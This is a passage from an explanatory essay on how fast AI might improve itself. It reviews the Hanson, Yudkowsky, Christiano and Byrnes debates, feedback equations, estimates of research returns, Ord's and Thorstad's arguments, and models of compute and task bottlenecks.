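The example is a good one, but if the reply means that growth data can't count against the theory, they can't support it either. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the search process to speed up growth if past changes had no clear connection with past speed-ups. In "Test Near, Apply Far", he argued that inventing new theories is far too easy, and that people should test them on familiar subjects with plenty of data before applying them to the distant future.

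Yudkowsky asked in return which well-tested ideas would have predicted the effects of human intelligence before there were any humans. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. Yudkowsky also argued that familiar data often fit several theories equally well. Moore's law might describe how chips improve with time, with investment, or with the amount of thinking researchers do. These descriptions all fit the same graph, and their predictions differ only when something changes the researchers. If computers do the research, the description based on thinking implies faster progress, while the one based on time implies no change.

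He did have one piece of historical evidence that better minds are not increasingly hard to find. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not take vastly longer to produce it. Hanson thought this evidence far from sufficient. It is a single case, and how evolution found a better brain may be a poor guide to how hard the next improvement would be for engineers.

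### Gradual or sudden: Christiano and Byrnes

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at AI research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and that people will already be using it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By this definition, a slow takeoff could still be over in a few years.

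In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, he described how this might look in the growth data. If the automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up 10% of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. The calculation has the same structure as his explanation of farming, and "automated" in it describes firms and factories, regardless of how the machines think.

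Yudkowsky debated the essay with Christiano in 2021. One of Yudkowsky's examples was human evolution, since human brains differ modestly from chimpanzee brains but humans have achieved enormously more. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a large gain. He argued that AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should have found most of the easy gains along the way. Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would give early warning of a takeoff, since regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from affecting most of the economy until very late.

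They did find one prediction they disagreed on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. This is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because both had considered the result improbable and progress can be faster than expected without a sudden jump. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish has risen fairly steadily for several years, as Christiano's view would suggest.

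Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks such trends track the wrong technology. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come from a method closer to how the human brain learns, rather than from language models. He guesses that once this method does anything impressive, it may take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, or at most three years for a team of ten, to get to an AI far better than people at almost everything. His scenario doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, since human researchers could do all the work.

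Byrnes's main evidence is that people invented farming, science and space travel with brains that hardly changed in the meantime. This suggests to him that a single learning method can master almost any subject without a separate design for each. He wants researchers to discover the principles of that method, which would not require scanning a particular brain or running a copy of it.

If Byrnes is right, the steady progress of language models is a poor guide to how suddenly the new method would improve, just as Yudkowsky thought Moore's law was a poor guide to progress in chips designed by much faster minds. But his theory is the kind Hanson warned against, because nobody can yet check how the new method behaves. The closest precedent, the transformer, gives little reason to expect a jump. Researchers at Google published this design, which most current language models use, in 2017, and developers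 then spent years and enormous amounts of computing power turning it into systems that could do a programmer's work. Byrnes has to explain why his method would need so much less time and computing power. The brain learns from far less text than a language model does, which is some support for his view, but we can't tell from this how much research engineers would need to match it.

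## Equations for AI that improves AI

Some analysts use an equation to describe how much one round of AI research would speed up the next, then work out what follows from it. Comparisons with farming, industry or the evolution of the brain do not show how large this effect would be.

### The speed explosion

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, considered what would happen if AI took over the work of making computers faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the idea with a simple sequence. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and equally productive AI researchers then replace them. The AI researchers take two years over the first doubling. Their new computers let them think twice as fast, so they finish the second doubling in one year, the third in six months, and so on. The total is

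2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

By the end of the fourth year, the model has gone through infinitely many doublings. Yudkowsky gave the same sequence in a 1996 essay he later marked obsolete. Chalmers called the result a "speed explosion" because the researchers get faster without necessarily getting more intelligent.

In the sequence, every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The rounds then last 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and they add up to 8 years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every round lasts 2 years. If each takes three times as much, the rounds get longer.

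The speed of the machines doesn't have to double each time either. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with finding roughly how much faster each generation has to be. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first, the rounds add up to about 3.3 years. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth is 10 times as fast, the rounds still get shorter, but their total grows without limit and the model never reaches infinite speed.

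### From research effort to an exponent

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI research, A is usually efficiency, meaning the amount of useful work AI does with a given amount of computing.
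- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β and λ are both 1, then each time technology doubles, it takes twice as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

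Jones assumed that β is above zero, which means that the percentage growth rate keeps falling if the number of researchers is fixed. He attributed the steady growth of technology in the past to the growing number of people available to do research.

AI changes this because better technology can itself supply more researchers. If C is the amount of computing power and A is the number of AI researchers that each unit of it can run, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

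dA/dt = k × A<sup>r</sup>, where r = 1 + λ − β

The constant k equals δ × C<sup>λ</sup>, so it stays the same as long as computing power does. The feedback exponent r determines how the growth rate changes. If r is below 1, percentage growth slows over time. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, percentage growth speeds up and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1. This ratio is ρ, the returns to research effort. If technology and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation requires L<sup>λ</sup> to rise exactly as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, so each doubling of research effort comes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. When λ is 1, the model is the same as Shulman's from 2008, with β equal to 1/ρ.

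Some papers use r for λ/β rather than for the exponent. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, so a reader who confuses them will still be right about whether growth accelerates, but wrong about how fast. For example, if λ is 1 and λ/β is 2, the exponent is only 1.5.

The table compares three values of β when λ is 1, A starts at 1, and k is 0.5 a year.

| Time | β = 2 (ρ = 0.5, r = 0) | β = 1 (ρ = 1, r = 1) | β = 0.5 (ρ = 2, r = 1.5) |
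|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 years | 2.95 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 3 | 7.4 | infinite |

In the first case A = 1 + 0.5t, a straight line. In the second A = e<sup>0.5t</sup>, which doubles about every 17 months. In the third A = 1/(1 − t/4)<sup>2</sup>, which goes to infinity as t approaches four years. The three cases are hard to tell apart after one year. The speed explosion is more extreme than any of them because it assumes that ideas never get harder to find, which makes β zero and r equal to 2.

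Like Shulman's equation, the step L = C × A works only if an AI researcher can do a human researcher's whole job.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

In his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it expected from self-improvement, so that historical evidence could rule some curves out. He didn't estimate ρ, but several researchers have since tried to estimate it for AI software.

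Researchers usually estimate ρ by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. It combines four measures of efficiency to estimate that efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled slightly more often than the research staff, and ρ is 1.07.

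Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used computer vision data, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for vision and language models. The last column of the table shows what each central estimate would imply if λ were 1 and both computing power and ρ stayed fixed. By the eleventh doubling, efficiency has already risen about a thousandfold.

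| Estimate | Data | Central ρ | Range | Length of the eleventh doubling if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 4.1 years |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7.6 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.8 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.9 months |
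| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2 weeks |

Daniel Eth and Davidson gave only a range, from 1 to 4. All but one of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. A value above 1 would not by itself make a takeoff fast. At 1.07, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would shorten the doubling time by only about a third.

The efficiency data are the weakest part of these estimates. Tadepalli prefers to measure the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. A study of 231 language models found that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. For image recognition, it halved about every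 nine months.

The fourth measure gives a very different result. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from innovations that help more as developers use more computing power. The other innovations gave a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period, or about 9% a year. On this measure alone, ρ would be roughly 0.1, compared with about 1.4 on the price measure. The difference matters because these takeoff models hold computing power fixed, so innovations that help mainly at larger scale might add much less.

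The measure of research effort has problems too. A count of employees leaves out differences in talent. Companies also greatly increased the computing power available for experiments over the same years, and if that produced some of the gains, crediting all of them to researchers makes ρ too high. The periods don't match either, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

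### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In these models, AI research only increases the number of AI researchers. Ord therefore thinks the models describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more effective.

Tadepalli thinks counting every researcher in the same units leads to an implausible conclusion. If enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, a developer could make up for any weakness in an AI system by running more copies of it.

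His own model separates two kinds of progress:

- Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing on the tasks it can already do.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

Halving the cost of an AI system that writes code doubles its efficiency, whereas capability increases when a new system can also design experiments and its predecessor could not. Tadepalli counts better work on a task AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, so he still assumes that quantity can replace quality within each task. He finds this easier to accept than the same assumption about research as a whole.

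In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI gets cheaper and becomes able to do more tasks, and both happen fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper, research is eventually limited by how fast people finish the tasks that AI can't do. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, developers have to spread the same computing power over more of them, and the effective number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and the explosion continues only if the lower of the two is above 1.

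The returns to efficiency are the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025, and Tadepalli attributes just under half of the growth to better software. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than this length and none longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people. If people did half the work, for example, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and the next to 8%.

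Tadepalli puts the returns to capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. But when he ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, the returns to capability and efficiency were both above 1 in only 49% of the runs. The returns to efficiency were the lower of the two in 80% of the runs. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He finds it more informative that uncertainty about one input, the growth of efficiency, accounts for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs.

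The capability estimate probably makes automation look too orderly. Choosing which experiment to run can take an experienced researcher ten minutes, yet it may be harder for AI than a programming task that takes a person a day. METR's tasks also come from a test suite, so their lengths may differ from those of the work in an AI laboratory. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so it suits AI with uneven abilities better than the older models do, but it can't describe AI that replaces researchers completely, as an emulation would.

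### Three feedback loops

Even if better software can't keep progress accelerating by itself, AI might also improve the chips it runs on or help to build more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, treats better software, better chips and more chips as three feedback loops, each with a different delay before an improvement can contribute to the next one. Forethought roughly estimates how likely each loop is to accelerate and how far it could go. The estimates of how far are in units of effective computing, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it.

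| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | all research at AI companies | about three months to train a new model | about 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | all research on computer hardware | many months to put designs into production | about 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | all work in building and running chip factories | years to build a factory | about 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold |

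Forethought expects companies to automate software research first, because it requires no physical work and they can record their own employees' work as training data. The loops would then add to each other. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. These estimates exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles.

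The figure for chip production is high because, if robots can build robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many more, which gives exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots raises the growth rate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. The argument requires machines that can do the physical work as well as the research, which is more than an emulated scientist alone could provide.

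The limits are much more speculative. For software, Forethought supposes that training the first AI as good as a top human expert takes 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. It estimates that a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same as the low end of Cotra's range, so training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought then guesses that software could become 10 million times more efficient than the brain, though nobody has the evidence to determine that number precisely.

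The chip technology figure assumes that engineers approach the physical minimum energy for ordinary computation. With current kinds of chips, the gain would be only about a hundredfold. Producing more chips could increase computing power about 100,000-fold using the energy available on Earth, and a further billionfold if people captured all the sun's energy from space.

Forethought describes three ways the feedback loops might combine. In a gradual scenario, progress begins to accelerate only once AI has also automated chip production, starting from roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024. In a bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly but stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and the slower hardware loops later drive further progress. In a rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens chip-making delays before software progress runs out.

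It also considers the maximum speed of progress. Effective computing for training has recently doubled about every three months. Forethought thinks that a doubling every day is conceivable, partly because developers can test some software changes in a day and partly because fruit flies can double their numbers, and so the number of fruit fly brains, in days. This shows that living things can copy some kind of computing machinery that quickly, but it is weak evidence that factories could make general-purpose chips at the same rate.

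### Accelerating growth that never diverges

The equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup> treats progress as continuous, so every small improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers have to finish training or building a system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the "generation time" and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

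If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, it reaches infinity after one year. If progress instead comes in year-long rounds, each adding A<sup>2</sup> to the current level, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of years, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount.

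In a model with separate rounds, A diverges in finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and A grows without limit as the rounds continue. The first condition requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement in each round. The improvements don't need to grow. If the rounds last a year, six months, three months and so on, A diverges after two years even if each round adds only one unit.

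Ord also found this intermediate kind of growth without separate rounds. In the equation dA/dt = A × log(A), growth accelerates because log(A) keeps rising, but log(A) rises too slowly for A to become infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 2 and t is in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the research community grew. Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way when progress is continuous, whereas all faster-than-exponential growth behaves this way when the generation time is fixed.

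Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could reduce the generation time to almost nothing. An AI system can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

A minimum generation time would eventually make growth in the speed explosion exponential. Suppose that no round can take less than three months, roughly the time it now takes to train a leading model. The first four rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and make the computers 16 times as fast. After that, each doubling takes three months, so speed rises 16-fold every year. Speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but this is still a fast takeoff by any ordinary standard.

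Ord expects a similar pattern in reality if each round improves AI by about the same percentage. Progress would start at the pace set by human researchers, accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, and then settle at a faster exponential rate. It would eventually level off as AI approached some limit. He adds that a takeoff could be dangerous even without acceleration, because AI that made research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year.

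Ord's results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognize from early data. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, it would never reach infinity, though many people would take the early figures as a sign that growth was about to diverge. Whether growth diverges depends on what happens at levels of A that nobody has observed yet. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would be useful additional evidence.

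Whether progress in AI appears to go to infinity also depends on what is measured. Suppose that AI makes one mistake every hour, then one a day, then one a year, and finally none. The time between mistakes has gone to infinity, but the success rate has only risen to 100%. METR's task lengths are partly a measure like the time between mistakes. An infinite task length would mean that AI could reliably do tasks like those in the test, however long they were, but it might still be poor at having new ideas.

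### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that such growth is so unusual that its supporters need very strong evidence, and that they have not provided it.

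His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but maintaining that rate took about 18 times as much research at the end as at the start.

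AI systems doing research might be faster or remember more than people, but Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problem, not from whoever works on it. Small increases in difficulty also add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

The equations already allow for diminishing returns, since β is above zero whenever ideas get harder to find. Growth can still accelerate if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad acknowledges that many models include diminishing returns, so the disagreement is about how quickly returns diminish.

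At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort increased 18-fold over the same period, or slightly more than four doublings. The ratio of these doublings, ρ, is therefore about 5, and Forethought gets a similar figure from historical data on the cost of computing. The diminishing returns in Thorstad's example are far too weak to stop a feedback loop if AI could do all the research.

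One limit of this reply is that chipmakers also spent more and more on factories and equipment, so adding AI researchers alone would have achieved less. Forethought agrees that counting only intellectual work would lower the estimate, but still expects it to be above 1. Chip research may also be a poor guide to AI software, for which the estimates of ρ are much closer to 1.

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is stronger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrated an explosion by supposing that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. If the systems then took over the design work, their intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its square, as in the speed explosion, and reach infinity 18 months later. In a working paper, Thorstad (2022) points out that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Correcting for this would reduce the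 exponent from 2 to about 1.8. This removes Bostrom's historical support for that model, but intelligence would still explode with the lower exponent.

Thorstad also objects to treating better hardware as greater intelligence. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Ord's paper contains a reply, which is that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially rising odds of beating any fixed opponent. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one for intelligence. Modeling how much research AI can do avoids the problem, but requires showing that the AI can do that research.

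Brain emulation was one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting rapid improvement. Engineers who had just built the first emulation might quickly simplify it, as Hanson had suggested in 2008. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason to think the simplifications would continue long enough to produce superintelligence, and Bostrom also expected them to run out. An analyst who leaves out emulation can't use this argument for a fast start, and Thorstad's doubts about a long intelligence explosion apply equally to other AI.

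The hardest part of Thorstad's objection to answer concerns evidence about the distant future. To support the claim that greater intelligence brings greater design ability, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Estimates of ρ use far more data, but they also cover only the past. Ord similarly argues from the mathematics that returns above 1 over some range are limited evidence that an explosion will continue.

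Population growth shows how badly such a projection can fail. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed soon afterwards, and the population has less than tripled since 1960. Ord accepts that some limit will stop every real process of this kind, but a model can still be accurate over a very large range before that happens. Forethought's estimate for software leaves room for about 40 doublings. If ρ fell below 1 after only ten of them, as it might in the bumpy scenario, the explosion would be much shorter than Bostrom imagined, but AI developers would still have about a thousand times as much effective computing as when it began.

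## Partial automation and bottlenecks

An emulation of a working scientist would keep all of her research abilities, but de novo AI takes over research tasks unevenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that developers published in 2026. Leading models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

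When AI can do only some research tasks, people must do the rest, and their pace limits overall progress. Shortages of other resources, such as computing power for experiments, can also slow research. Emulated scientists would remove the limit set by people, but they would still need computing power for their experiments.

### AI as a complete worker

Many models of self-improving AI begin after the difficult part of automation is over. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that someone invents an AI that perfectly substitutes for a human AI researcher. A company's research labor is then

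L = H + C × A

where H is the number of human researchers and C × A is the number of AI researchers, as in the feedback equation. A company with 1,000 people and enough computing power for 9,000 AI researchers has 10,000 researchers in total. If better software doubles A, it has 19,000.

Adding the number of AI researchers to the number of human researchers implies that one more AI always contributes as much as one more person, however many of each the company already has. That is false if the AI can write code but can't choose experiments.

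Models of the whole economy often make the same assumption. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments that AI could make world output grow by more than 30% a year. In one calculation, they divided Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power by the performance of AI hardware per dollar, and found that about $15,000 of hardware might run one AI worker. If workers that cheap could replace the average employee, and society invested at least a fifth of its output, growth in their model would exceed 30% a year even without technological progress. As in Hanson's emulation scenario, the result depends mainly on the price of a complete worker. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software exists, so it isn't evidence that AI will be able to do a whole job.

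Erdil and Besiroglu thought widespread automation and explosive growth were about as likely as not by 2100, and warned against high confidence in that estimate. They also describe a model that Hanson published in 2001, seven years before he debated Yudkowsky, in which machines gradually take over jobs. While machines are expensive, they do only the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over people. Once they become cheap enough, they do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which Hanson assumed computers were improving.

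### Combining labor with computing power

To describe research that needs more than labor, economists use a production function, a formula for how much a given combination of inputs produces. Whitfill and Wu use a common one:

F = [γ × K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ) × L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

- F is the effective amount of research.
- K is the computing power available for experiments.
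- L is research labor, from people or machines.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher.

Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, because a company can make up for a shortage of one with plenty of the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one increasingly determines the result. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup> × L<sup>1−γ</sup>.

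Suppose the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. The formula then simplifies to

F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If computing power K and labor L both start at 1, F is 1. With ten times the labor and the same computing power, F is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. With a hundred times the labor, it is 1.98. As labor grows without limit, the second term in the denominator shrinks to zero and F approaches 2.

Emulated researchers would face this same limit. A laboratory that replaced each of its scientists with ten thousand emulations would still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. Emulation guarantees that the new workers can do the whole job, so they can be added to L, but it does not change K or σ.

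The limit depends very strongly on the elasticity. The table keeps the equal weights and the fixed computing power and changes only σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research with ten times the labor | Research with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |

A limit on F can turn an explosion into slowing growth. In the earlier example, where ρ was 2, research was proportional to AI labor and efficiency became infinite after four years. If research also needs a fixed supply of computing power, with equal weights and σ equal to 0.5, progress from the same starting point is much slower.

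| Time | Efficiency if research needs only labor | Efficiency if it also needs fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 4 | 2.6 |
| 3 years | 16 | 4 |
| 4 years | infinite | 5.8 |

Whitfill and Wu derive the general conditions for explosive progress. If σ is above 1, the usual rule applies, and progress explodes when ρ is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if new ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

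In the borderline case of σ = 1, ρ has to be higher than 1 divided by labor's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labor's weight is also a third, ρ has to be above 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates from chess, computer vision or language models. This calculation assumes that better software doesn't make experiments cheaper, which is disputed.

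### Models that automate one task at a time

Economists can drop the assumption of a complete worker by splitting the work into tasks. A task-based model of AI research usually works as follows:

1. Divide research into many small tasks.
2. Specify which of them AI can do at its current level.
3. Assign people and AI to the tasks in whatever way produces the most research.
4. Combine the results, usually with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, because a finished program is worth little until someone decides what to test with it.
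5. Calculate how much this research improves AI, then return to step 2 with the better system.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, presents an early model of this kind. Davidson assumed that the share of mental tasks AI can do rises with the effective computing power used to train it. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips and attracts more investment, which increases the effective computing power available to train the next system. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of all mental tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do 100%. He guessed that training AI to reach 100% would take roughly 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training it to reach 20%, and his median estimate for the time between the two was about three years.

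In the model, AI that can do everything appears only at the end of the takeoff, so the model does not start with anything like an emulated researcher. It instead requires a guess about how much harder the last tasks are than the early ones. An emulation gains all of its abilities at once, so it has no such gap between early and late tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, extended this approach to the whole economy in 2025 with its GATE model. The model links growth in computing power to the automation of tasks, and links both to an economy where faster growth funds more investment in AI. According to Tadepalli, models of this kind, including Davidson's and GATE, set the elasticity between tasks between 0.5 and 0.67. GATE uses 0.61, with an upper bound of 0.83.

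Small differences in this number have large effects, as a formula from Tadepalli's own model shows. Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks, and AI labor is free and unlimited. People leave those tasks to AI and move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. If the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, which is an elasticity of 0, research goes twice as fast. If a plentiful supply of finished work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, it goes faster still. When AI can do a share α of the tasks, the most that research can speed up is

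(1/(1 − α))<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Maximum speed-up with half of the tasks automated | Maximum speed-up with 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | about 370 |
| 0.83 | 59 | about 760,000 |

With half of the tasks automated, raising the elasticity from GATE's usual value to its upper bound increases the maximum speed-up tenfold. If the elasticity is overestimated, no amount of AI labor would make up the difference. The table also gives some support to the view that partial automation could have dramatic effects. At every elasticity above 0.5 in the table, research could in principle go more than a hundred times as fast while people still did a tenth of the tasks.

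In practice, AI labor is limited too. If it equals ten times the human workforce and σ is 0.5, research goes 3.6 times as fast when AI can do half the tasks and 11 times as fast when it can do 90%. Automating the rest would add almost nothing, because people and AI together amount to only 11 times the original workforce. If the AI is a complete worker, such as an emulation, that can do every task, the analyst can skip these calculations and count workers. Tadepalli leaves computing power for experiments out of his model, so all these figures show only how much the tasks left to people slow research.

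### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies the feedback models, calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2018 model, which Jones helped develop, in which growth stays limited even though automation covers nearly all tasks. As machines make some tasks very cheap, the remaining tasks make up a growing share of total cost, and growth depends increasingly on them. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live music gets more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

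Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied the idea to the American economy in their 2026 paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They used past data to estimate how much automation had contributed to growth, then projected a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates slowly in their projection, with output only about 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration.

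Davidson's three-year takeoff also comes from a model with complementary tasks, so weak links alone can't explain the difference. Jones and Tonetti based the pace of future automation on the historical record, while Davidson based it on the growth of computing power for AI and the extra speed that AI would add. Each weak link holds progress back only briefly if AI takes over the remaining tasks within a few years. But if AI takes over the easy tasks quickly and needs decades for the rest, a very capable AI could have a modest effect for a long time.

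Cunningham and colleagues find weak links inside the training process as well. Suppose that training a model has two necessary steps, each of which uses half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step then needs only a thousandth as much computing power, the total falls by just under half. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has made the improvements it can, then slows until AI learns to improve something else.

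AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. Many improvements to algorithms are easy to check, because a program can measure whether training took less compute. Doctors, managers and teachers rarely get such quick and clear feedback. AI research could then accelerate while the wider economy changed much less. This outcome would be hard to produce with emulations, since an emulated engineer would also have the ordinary human abilities that other jobs require.

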